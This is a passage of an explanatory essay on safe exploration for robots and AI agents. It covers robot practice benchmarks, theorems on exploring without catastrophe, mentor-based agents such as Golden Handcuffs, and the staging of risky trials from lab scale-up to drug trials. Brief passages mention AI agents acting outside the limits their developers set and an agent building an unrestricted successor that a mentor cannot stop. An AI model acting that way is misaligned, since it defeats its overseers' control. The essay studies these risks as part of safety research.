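Kowalski and colleagues then used the camera-based policy to teach a second one that had no cameras, only the robot's position, speed and contact forces. This took ten minutes on top of the first policy's 40. The two policies together used five human demonstrations per task, plus an unreported number of corrections. The second policy succeeded in 133 of 140 tests, including 73 of the 80 on the new board. It had help from a person, who had guided the arm through each new task once to show it where the socket was.

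More practice didn't always help. The new policy inserted a DSUB plug, an older type of computer connector, in only five of ten attempts. After ten more minutes of practice by itself, it succeeded in none. With a new camera-based teacher instead, which had trained on that plug for 20 minutes, it succeeded in all ten. The amount of real practice a robot needs therefore depends heavily on how it learns from each attempt.

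Physical Intelligence has used practice in the real world to train robots on longer tasks. Its π*0.6 model, from 2025, learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. A second network estimates how close the robot is to success at each moment, which shows whether an action made things better or worse than expected. The main model trains on all these actions, each labelled good or bad, and is given the "good" label when it acts. It practised tasks such as making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, with hundreds of attempts in a typical round. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

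Each of those skills needed a specialist version of the model. Physical Intelligence later reported that π0.7, a single general model, matched the specialists. Such a model could greatly reduce the practice needed for each new task. But if π0.7 learned from recordings of the specialists' attempts, it still depended on their practice and made that practice reusable.

### How reliable robots are in late 2026

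Robots are improving quickly, but from a low level. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and reports that the share of tasks the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Performance on precision tasks had not measurably improved in the year to August 2026 but has improved rapidly since. The two highest-ranked systems are now general language models, ahead of models designed for robots.

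PhAIL, a test on a real robot arm, shows that AI models still fall well short of people at handling objects. The arm has to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. An item counts as a failure if the robot loses it outside the work area, leaves it on the table at the end or triggers a safety stop (Arkhangelskiy, 2026, *PhAIL*). For comparison, people steer the same arm remotely. In May 2026, the best of four publicly available models took about seven times as long per item as the people did. The best model went about four minutes on average between requests for human help, according to slides from *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026).

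By late 2026, the PhAIL leaderboard listed reliability as 94.7% for people steering the arm and 71.2% for the best model. Since people also failed sometimes, some failures probably come from the gripper or the remote controls. If these figures are success rates for single items and failures are independent, people would handle ten items without a failure 58% of the time, and the best model 3%.

Long tasks are hard for this reason. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that on LADDER, another benchmark, even the best models complete only about a third of tasks with eight to ten consecutive actions. A model that got each action right 88% of the time would do about that well. Small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one is better. According to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World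 Deployment*, 90% success in 70 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 96%.

Language models controlling a simulated humanoid also move around better than they handle objects. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports on a November 2026 test of nine models. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing packages, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. When they did lift a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it. In a separate test, seven of the nine broke a dish after being told it was fragile.

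Some of these failures may have little to do with lack of practice. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts. After researchers gave the same model control software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten and took about a quarter of the time. It therefore makes sense to check whether the robot's controls are the problem before planning thousands of practice runs.

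### Video models and borrowed experience

A video world model learns from recordings to predict the next images. Developers can use one as a simulator, as Yin and colleagues did with their robot play data, or turn it into a robot controller. They hope that a model trained on videos of millions of objects falling, bending and breaking will need little practice with physical objects.

Some evidence supports this. Stanford HAI's *technical performance* report describes tests of Google DeepMind's Veo 3 across more than 18,000 generated videos, in which the model could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) describes a robot controller, now deployed at Audi, built on a model that also generates images, video and sound. Video prediction accounted for over 95% of the computation used to train that underlying model. A smaller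 version in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) set a record on a robot benchmark, though that benchmark is a simulation.

These models learn mostly from recordings of things other people have already tried. Someone had to drop a glass for a camera to record it breaking, but that one recording can help train any number of robots. A good model can also combine recordings to predict a situation that nobody filmed. However, it can't reliably predict the effect of an action unlike any in its data, and it may predict success too often if that data mostly shows successes, as Yin and colleagues found.

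Ordinary video also doesn't record force. A hand that presses on the jar with 5 newtons looks almost the same as one that presses with 10, until the jar slips. Two models can therefore fit the same footage equally well but predict different grip forces. To learn how hard to squeeze, a robot needs data from hands with force sensors, or it has to pick up the jar itself.

The demand for such data shows how much real experience robots still lack. Understanding AI reports that the largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours, less than two years of one person's full-time work. In May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film its cleaners' movements and sell the recordings to robotics companies. Other companies have workers wear gloves or exoskeletons that record more than a camera can. When robots learn from these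 recordings, the workers do the exploring, at their normal level of risk, and the robots' first attempts can be much less clumsy.

### Where it is easy to practise safely

Handling objects is the easiest of the four kinds of task to make safe. A laboratory can keep people out of the robot's reach, pad the surfaces and give the robot cheap objects. Any damage usually stays in the room. A technician can also put a dropped block back on the table, whereas a trader can't take back an order and a persuader can't restore someone's earlier opinion.

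Engineers can also limit how hard a robot pushes. Kowalski and colleagues kept their robot within a region about 3 centimetres across and used a controller that makes the arm give way like a spring. If the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, a robot that tries to move 1 centimetre into a solid surface pushes with about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The learning algorithm can then try almost anything within those limits, because the protection doesn't depend on it choosing safe actions. Speed limits offer similar protection by reducing the arm's kinetic energy. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms carries 10 joules at 2 metres per second but only about 0.16 at a quarter of a metre per second.

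These protections stop working when the task itself needs force, speed or sharp tools. A robot that can push with only 10 newtons can't hammer in a nail, and the same 10 newtons behind a knife can cause a serious injury. In surgery, the forces that cut tissue also do the harm, and nobody can reset a patient after a failed attempt. Surgical robots can practise on models first, but living tissue bleeds and varies from one patient to the next. A car slow and light enough to make every collision harmless couldn't do its job.

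Even a slow and gentle robot is harder to train safely in a home than in a laboratory. It may meet a child, a pet or a pan of hot oil, and the objects it practises on belong to someone. Cutting the power isn't always safe either. A robot arm on a table can just stop, but a humanoid may fall on somebody. Understanding Robots reports that some of Agility Robotics' older humanoids occasionally shut down while crouching, because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Tests on new robots would probably have missed this fault.

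A robot that works around people also has to predict how they will react, which is again a problem. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulator that assumed workers would always walk to the nearest robot. They didn't, and the mistake greatly affected how well the system worked. A robot can safely learn how a box behaves in a padded cell, but it can't learn how workers behave there.

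## What can be proved about exploring safely

A robot arm that is too weak to hurt anyone can try almost anything. Without such a limit, an agent has to choose which untried actions to risk. Researchers have proved several theorems about when an agent can explore safely. Each theorem relies on an assumption about the world or about the help available to the agent, and its guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

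### Heaven or Hell

Kosoy's pair of worlds shows the basic obstacle to exploring safely. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads into a trap, and the agent can't tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Suppose each step in heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in hell gives 0, over T steps in total. The first step gives the same reward whichever action the agent takes, so the wrong action loses T − 1 in reward. If the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p, its expected regret is p × (T − 1) in the world where that action is wrong and (1 − p) × (T − 1) in the other world. At least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more, whatever p is.

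Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because it is reset after every attempt or can get from any state to any other. Some researchers instead measure success only against the best policy from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent stuck where every action is equally bad does perfectly well.

### Why endless curiosity is fatal

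Even this forgiving kind of success is dangerous for an agent to pursue in every world. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose policy approaches the best value still available to them in every world that a computer program could describe. They proved that such an agent will almost surely be destroyed or incapacitated.

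The theorem shows that any event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed probability of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. They also assume there is no heaven, meaning no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

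The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries a risky plan five times and never again, although the right situation for it keeps coming up. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent completes the plan a sixth time, after which the agent gets the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying the plan forever. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000.

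The theorem gives no time limit, so the destruction could be very far off. It also applies only to agents that rule out no computable world, however far-fetched. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal child would have had to test this by jumping. Someone who knows about gravity can skip the test, but will stay wrong forever if they live in the odd world where it would have worked.

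An agent with good prior knowledge can do the same. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises expected value given its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

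At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action already gives a reward, so trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance it assigns to the action ever giving a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But its safety depends on its prior beliefs, and bad ones could lead it into a trap.

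### Only going where one can return

Novice pilots of model helicopters first fly low enough that they can cut the power and still land safely. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) formalizes this habit. Suppose someone may recall the agent at an unpredictable moment. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if some return plan would then get the agent home with a probability of at least 0.98, given what the agent believes about the world.

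The way home has to be a plan the agent could follow without knowing which world it is in. Suppose the only way out of a valley is north in one possible world and west in another, and the agent can't come back from a wrong turn. Each world has a way home, but an agent that thinks the two equally likely will get home only half the time. A list of safe places isn't enough either, because the same step can be part of one plan that gets the agent home and another that doesn't.

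Moldovan and Abbeel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a safe policy exists. They showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a famously hard type into a map on which the agent has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to decide this for every map would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, but some safe policies fail it. In one small example, the risk calculated this way was twice the true risk.

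Some caution improved exploration in a simulation of a rover on a real patch of Mars, two kilometres by one. Each run's score measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. With no safety rule, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 at a safety level of 98%, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. At 100%, it could not explore at all.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's beliefs about its world are sound. It also covers only getting home, so a rover that crushes an instrument on the way still counts as safe. Designers must also decide what counts as home. If home includes having the powder unfired, a laboratory agent can never use its furnace, because firing can't be undone. Ray and colleagues raised the same objection to rules that require every action to be reversible.

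### Growing a safe set from a safe start

Someone tuning a machine can often assume that a small change to a setting has a small effect. SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues, bases its safety guarantee on this assumption. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe and a known limit on how steeply the safety measure can change.

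Suppose a dial at 0 has a safety margin of 0.5, and the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of the dial. The margin can't run out within a distance of 0.5, so every setting from −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, including those nobody has tested. The agent tries 0.5 and finds a margin of 0.3, which extends the known safe range to 0.8. At 0.8 it finds a margin of 0.1, which extends the range to 0.9. If measurements are noisy, the agent uses a cautious lower estimate. A reading of 0.5 that could be off by 0.1 guarantees safety only within a distance of 0.4.

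*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, after a finite number of measurements, the safe set must grow unless no further growth is possible at the chosen accuracy. But the safe set can never jump over unsafe settings, however few there are. If a setting 0.3 away is unsafe, the slope limit means that the margin at the current setting must be less than 0.3, so the certified range ends before the unsafe setting. If every setting between 1.0 and 1.2 is unsafe and the best setting is 2, an agent that starts at 0 will never try the best one. With several dials, the agent may find a way around the unsafe region, but only if a safe path exists. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims only for the best setting within the largest safe set that the agent can reach from its starting point.

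SafeOpt may also run unnecessary tests. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, including those already known to be poor, and proposes expanding it only where the best setting might be.

The safety guarantee can fail if the assumed slope limit is too low. If the agent assumes a limit of 1 and the true slope is 2, a margin of 0.5 can run out at a distance of 0.25, but the agent will still treat settings up to 0.5 away as safe. Some popular versions of SafeOpt don't use a slope limit. One, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), tunes the controllers of small flying robots and relies instead on a statistical model's margins of error. That model has to suit the real system, and a smooth model may not if the system has a sharp threshold, as Takahara and colleagues' crystal films did.

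*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) combines a slope limit with the requirement that a moving robot be able to return, which keeps it out of dead ends. It proves that the robot will eventually explore everything it can safely reach and return from, to within a chosen tolerance.

### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action without trying it, by asking a mentor what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks the mentor. The agent never finds out how close it came to disaster. The paper defines regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

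Access to a mentor isn't enough to make an agent safe. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many types, each with its own right action. Suppose there are 10,000 types, and a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, or 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 times has to guess for at least 9,000 types, and will typically guess wrong for about half of them. It then takes some 450,000 wrong steps, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

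The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn from examples. The second is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is less safe than doing what the mentor would do now by at most an amount proportional to the difference between the situations.

The agent then predicts the mentor's action and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. This keeps its mistakes rare and small. As the planned number of steps grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero.

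In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor in a world with traps. Kosoy had earlier proved a guarantee for worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent can eventually ask about every one, while the 2025 result allows infinitely many. The agent can earn less than the mentor by reaching worse states or by acting worse in the states it reaches, and the proof limits both losses.

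For this guarantee, the agent must ask a lot of questions. Ignoring constants, the share of steps on which it asks one is guaranteed to be at most T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, that limit is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, the limit takes 10^22 steps to fall to 10%. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

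The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray looks much like a 3.1 mm spot, but if the cancer risk jumps for spots larger than 3 mm, the agent should treat them as different. To do that, it would have to know about the jump already or use a description of the spots that reflects it.

### Doing nothing

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) considered an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain from acting. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it either uses the policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains for a reward of 0. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what the policy would have earned.

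Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that does this can have infinite expected regret from its first round alone if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee good results if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent risks a huge loss if it acts and may miss a gain in every round if it doesn't.

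Their algorithm works between these extremes. It assumes that the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent sets a trusted region around the most familiar situation, with a radius of ln T (about 13.8 for a million rounds), and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and uses the policy in each cell until the results show that the reward there is negative. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, no single trial can lose much more than 14, while the total gain over a million rounds can be as much as a million.

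The average regret per round then goes to zero for any fixed mix of situations, though slowly if unfamiliar ones are common. The algorithm works because it can recover from every mistake it risks making. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss in their model stops being catastrophic if the agent has enough rounds to make up for it. An agent may be able to make up for a trading loss, but not for a patient's death. The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which isn't true for a robot cooling a hot reaction.

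### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a mentor with pessimism about anything new. Its agent doesn't need a measure of similarity, a limited number of states or a list of dangers. The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its world and gives simpler models more weight. AIXI updates these weights as it learns and takes the action with the highest expected value.

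Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent believe that rewards could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. The agent never receives this penalty. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a lot. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to being held by golden handcuffs.

At each step t, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent proceeds as follows:

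1. It predicts the value of carrying on with its best policy, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. If the prediction is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − g)) steps, where g is the discount factor.
3. If neither happens, the agent takes the action it considers best.

A small suspicion is enough to make the agent call in a mentor. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. This bound falls to −1 when p is 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% if L is 999.

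The random periods under a mentor let the agent discover good strategies that it would be too cautious to try on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret is sublinear, so its average regret per step goes to zero. For large enough T, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

They also prove that the agent defers to its mentors with "vanishing frequency". The word describes what happens in the limit, and the share of time under mentors can stay high for a very long time. It depends on how long each period lasts and how long the agent waits for the next one. For g = 0.99, a period near step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the average gap between periods is 99 steps. Mentors are therefore in control for 230/(230 + 99), or about 70%, of the time. The same calculation gives these figures, leaving out the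 handovers caused by low predicted value:

| Step number | Chance of a random period starting | Length of the period | Share of time under mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

An agent that acts once a second reaches a million steps in under 12 days and a billion in about 32 years. Agents that look further ahead, which have a higher g, need more mentoring. Near step one million, the share of time under mentors is 19% for g = 0.9 and 96% for g = 0.999. The mentors can be trusted AI policies instead of people, but the total time under mentors never stops growing, even as its share shrinks.

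By contrast, the expected number of handovers caused by low predicted value has a fixed limit however long the agent runs. That limit can still be large, about 6.9 million steps if L is 999, g is 0.99 and the true world takes 100 bits to describe.

### What the agent will never be first to do

The safety result covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy will never cause the event unless a mentor has caused it first.

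The proof roughly mirrors the one about curiosity, in which an imagined heaven kept the agent exploring. This agent considers it possible that the world is just like the real one until the event first happens, and then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent's past experience can't rule this world out, because the event has never happened. If the event is simple to describe, the world is simple too, so the agent gives it a fair amount of weight. An action that would complete the event then has a predicted value of −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has a predicted value above −1, so it never chooses such an action itself.

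The protection weakens as the event recurs. If L is 1,000 times as large as 2^(K + C), the agent's own policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, so those must come from mentors or the world itself.

Nobody has to name the dangerous event in advance, which is an advantage over Barrington's absolute prohibitions. But the event has to be simple, because each extra bit in its description doubles the L required, and a program that detects "somebody has been seriously hurt" could be very long. The program's input is also limited to what the agent observes, so harm that leaves no trace there isn't covered.

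A large L also weakens the performance guarantee. With L at 999, a single mentor, and the other numbers as before, the bound on the agent's shortfall guarantees nothing until the agent has taken more than 10^25 steps. Each doubling of L multiplies that number by about 64. An L of 999 covers almost no events, only those with descriptions shorter than ten bits. These formulas describe the worst case, and a real agent might do far better, but this isn't guaranteed.

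Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other problems. The agent isn't computable, so any version someone builds will be an approximation, and the theorems don't automatically apply to it. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. "The furnace goes above 1,000 °C for the first time" is a simple event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave that firing to a mentor, even if only a spoonful of powder were at stake. The agent could also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Mentors also have to take over in situations they didn't create. For example, a surgeon who would never have made a particular cut may not know how to save the patient afterwards.

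### Experiments that no mentor would try

Guarantees based on mentors compare the agent with its mentors, so if both would cause an explosion in the laboratory, the agent's regret is zero. The agent can be safe only if its mentors are safe, which the theorems assume.

This matters most for experiments that nobody has run. Suppose the only way to find out whether a new mixture explodes is to heat it. The Golden Handcuffs agent won't be the first to heat it if the event is simple enough and L is large enough. Either a mentor does it and bears the risk, or the experiment never happens. The theorem doesn't help the mentor decide whether to run the experiment.

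A mentor's good safety record doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues point out that mentors may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because those are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. Copying such a mentor is safe, but asking the mentor to approve a new plan may not be, because the mentor's record covers only familiar actions.

One reply is that mentors can assess the risk of a new step before taking it. A chemist can read about similar mixtures, calculate how much heat the reaction might release and start with a few milligrams. They can also use the agent's analysis. Once mentors have taken a step often enough, the agent may be able to take it by itself. Under Kosoy's theorem, an agent can even outdo its mentor. If the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one, the agent eventually gets nearly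 the best possible reward. A bolder mentor can therefore teach an agent more than a cautious one, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using bolder mentors if formal verification can show that they are safe.

This is a good answer to the worry that agents with mentors can never learn anything new. But the safety of a new step then comes from the mentor's knowledge, not from the theorem. If existing evidence shows that the step is safe, the designers could in principle give that evidence to the agent. If no evidence does, the mentor is in the same position as the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem. A person can at least refuse, or ask for the consent of everyone at risk. The chemist can also work behind a blast shield, which limits the harm even if everyone's predictions are wrong.

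## Planning, staging and refusing real-world trials

A blast shield is only useful if somebody has worked out how big the blast could be. The same goes for most safeguards, so the planning has to come before the first trial. A reasonable order is:

1. Name the cheapest trial that would settle the question, counting expected harm as a cost.
2. Rate its worst outcome by whether anyone could reverse it, how large it would be and who would bear it.
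3. Choose who or what will do the exploring.
4. Start at the smallest scale that still gives a meaningful result.
5. Before starting, write down what will end the trial and what "stopping" involves.
6. Enlarge the trial only when the results match predictions made beforehand.

If step 2 turns up irreversible harm to people who haven't agreed to it, and no smaller trial would answer the question, the trial shouldn't go ahead.

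### One reaction from vial to tank

Suppose an AI agent in a company's laboratory finds an additive that doubles the yield of a reaction in 10-millilitre vials. The company wants to make 100 litres at a time. The reaction gives off heat, and nobody knows whether such a large batch would overheat.

A much cheaper trial might settle the question as well as a 100-litre batch would. A calorimeter, which measures heat, can show how strongly the reaction speeds up as it warms, using a tiny sample. If a vial bursts behind a shield, the company loses only the vial, but a bursting tank could kill workers and send fumes into the homes of neighbours who gain nothing from a better yield. The company should therefore begin with the calorimeter and the vial, and use an automated rig so that nobody has to stand nearby.

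The chemists decide to end any run in which the mixture gets more than 5 °C warmer than its surroundings. Cutting the power would stop the stirrer and the cooling pump, so they have the rig flood the vessel with cold solvent instead. Amodei and colleagues similarly point out that suddenly stopping may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

Writing these rules early is important because people under pressure find reasons to continue. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven people died.

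Next the chemists predict what will happen in larger vessels. Suppose the calorimeter shows that heat production doubles with every 10 °C. A vessel with ten times the volume has less than half as much surface per litre to lose heat through. Let D be the number of degrees by which the mixture ends up warmer than its surroundings, and k the number of times larger the vessel is than the vial. Then

D = 0.5 × k^(1/3) × 2^(D/10).

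The 0.5 comes from the vial. The first two factors would give the warming if heat production stayed constant, and the last one adds the extra heat that the warming causes.

| Volume | Final temperature above surroundings | Loss of cooling that would cause a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 millilitres | 0.5 °C | 91% |
| 100 millilitres | 1.2 °C | 80% |
| 1 litre | 2.8 °C | 56% |
| 10 litres | 10 °C | 6% |
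| 100 litres | never settles | already a runaway |

Above about 12 litres the equation has no solution. The reaction heats itself faster than the vessel can cool it, until the mixture boils, bursts the vessel or runs out of ingredients. This danger isn't apparent at the first three sizes, where the warming slightly more than doubles from each size to the next. Someone who extended that trend would expect about 15 °C of warming at 100 litres.

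The company can therefore learn that the full tank is dangerous without filling it. Even the 10-litre run would break the 5 °C rule. The company could instead use many one-litre vessels, or add a cooling coil and start the series again. The calculation assumes good stirring and vessels of the same shape, so the chemists still have to check it against each run. If the one-litre run warms by 4 °C instead of 2.8 °C, they should stop scaling up even though 4 °C is within the limit, because their model has missed something.

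### Choosing the explorer

A human chemist can notice a smell that no sensor measures and stop for a reason nobody wrote down. But people are slow, get tired and can get hurt.

A fixed automated rig works through settings that people chose, so they can check every step before it runs, including the worst outcome the listed volumes and temperatures could cause. But if something goes wrong that its stopping rules don't cover, the rig will keep working through the list.

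A narrow agent, such as an optimiser allowed to pick any temperature between 20 and 60 °C, learns from each result and so may need fewer runs. People can test the extremes themselves when there is only one setting, but ten settings with five values each give almost ten million combinations, which is too many for anyone to check.

A general agent could redesign the experiment, or realise that an old measurement makes the rest of it unnecessary. It is probably the best of the four at reducing exploration, but its actions are the hardest to limit because nobody can list everything it might try. AI agents sometimes act outside the limits their developers set, so those limits should be built into equipment or permissions that the agent can't change.

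It usually makes sense for the most capable system to plan a trial and the least capable system that can answer the question to carry it out. In the example, the general agent would propose temperatures, a chemist would check them and the rig would test them. This doesn't work for every task. A fixed script can't hold a conversation, for example, so a general agent may be the only practical option. Safety then has to come from the choice of topic, the number of conversations and the participants' consent.

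### Whether exploring and executing can stay separate

An exploration-execution split is harder to defend when the explorer has to act in the real world, especially if conditions keep changing.

Medicine gives the best reason to think that exploration and execution can stay separate. Researchers test new doses on a few closely watched volunteers, while other doctors mostly prescribe doses that have already passed. The researchers' mistakes can harm the volunteers, but there are few of them and they agreed to the risk. The other doctors also keep learning from how patients respond, but this isn't exploration, because they would have prescribed those treatments anyway. An AI executor could likewise learn from the results of its ordinary actions. If those results drifted from its predictions, it could fall back on an older policy and send the question to the explorer.

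The case against the split is that an executor can become dangerous without doing anything new. Suppose the company settles on 10-litre vessels after all. If a deposit on the walls cuts the cooling by more than 6%, the reaction runs away even under the approved recipe. The explorer may not discover such a change in time. If a series of trials takes six weeks and conditions change every month, the executor always relies on outdated results. Its own records may not help, since a store that never places a larger order has no record of whether the extra stock would sell. And a large trader changes the market it has studied by using what it learned.

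The split between explorer and executor still seems workable as a division of permissions, provided that the explorer's conditions resemble the executor's and its results arrive while they still apply. If either condition fails, the executor has to do some exploring under the same staged limits, and it needs wider safety margins. For example, a one-litre vessel can lose more than half of its cooling before the reaction runs away, which gives someone time to notice the deposit.

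### What a clean record proves

If trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failing, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

Three hundred clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million trials takes three million clean trials, or almost six years at one minute each. Small groups can miss even common harms. A harm that affects 30% of people has a 34% chance (0.7^3) of not appearing in a group of three.

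Greater precision also requires many more runs. NVIDIA calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 1,030 runs has a true success rate between 88.0% and 91.8%. That range is about a quarter as wide as the one from 70 runs, but it took almost 15 times as many.

Testing safeguards separately can save many trials. If 300 clean runs show that a reaction runs away less than 1% of the time, and 300 test blasts show that the shield fails less than 1% of the time, both should happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Showing this directly would take 30,000 trials. The shortcut gives slightly less confidence, and it doesn't work if one cause, such as a very large blast, tends to produce both failures.

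The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 5% of the drums a supplier delivers contain a dangerous impurity, and all 300 runs used the same drum. There is a 95% chance that the drum was clean and that no run could have revealed the problem. The 300 runs therefore test only one of the supplier's drums. Copies of one AI model can likewise share a weakness, and if a thousand of them meet the situation that triggers it on the same day, they will all fail.

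Some effects don't occur in small trials. A navigation app that sends ten cars down a quiet street saves each driver time, but if it sends a thousand, it creates a traffic jam. Repeating the ten-car trial would only make the wrong conclusion, that the route also works for a thousand cars, look more certain. Increasing the number of cars gradually would help, as long as the jam builds slowly enough for someone to react.

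Harms can also be too small or too rare for any stopping rule to catch. A flaw that seriously hurts one user in 100,000 will almost certainly not appear in a trial with 300 people, but it will hurt about 100 people if the service has ten million users. If a change wastes five minutes for each of a million people, no one will complain much, yet the total is over 40 years of full-time work. Developers therefore need a limit on total harm as well as on harm per trial.

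### How drug trials are staged

Drug testing is the most developed form of staged exploration on people. Researchers first look for a dose that does no apparent harm to animals, convert it to a human equivalent and usually start at a tenth of that or less. In phase 1, they look for safe doses in a group of typically 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, assigning the treatments at random. If regulators approve the drug, monitoring continues in phase 4, because the absence of a side effect in 3,000 patients only shows that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000.

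In early cancer trials, researchers often raise the dose using a rule called 3+3. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a serious reaction. If two or more patients have serious reactions at any dose, the increases stop.

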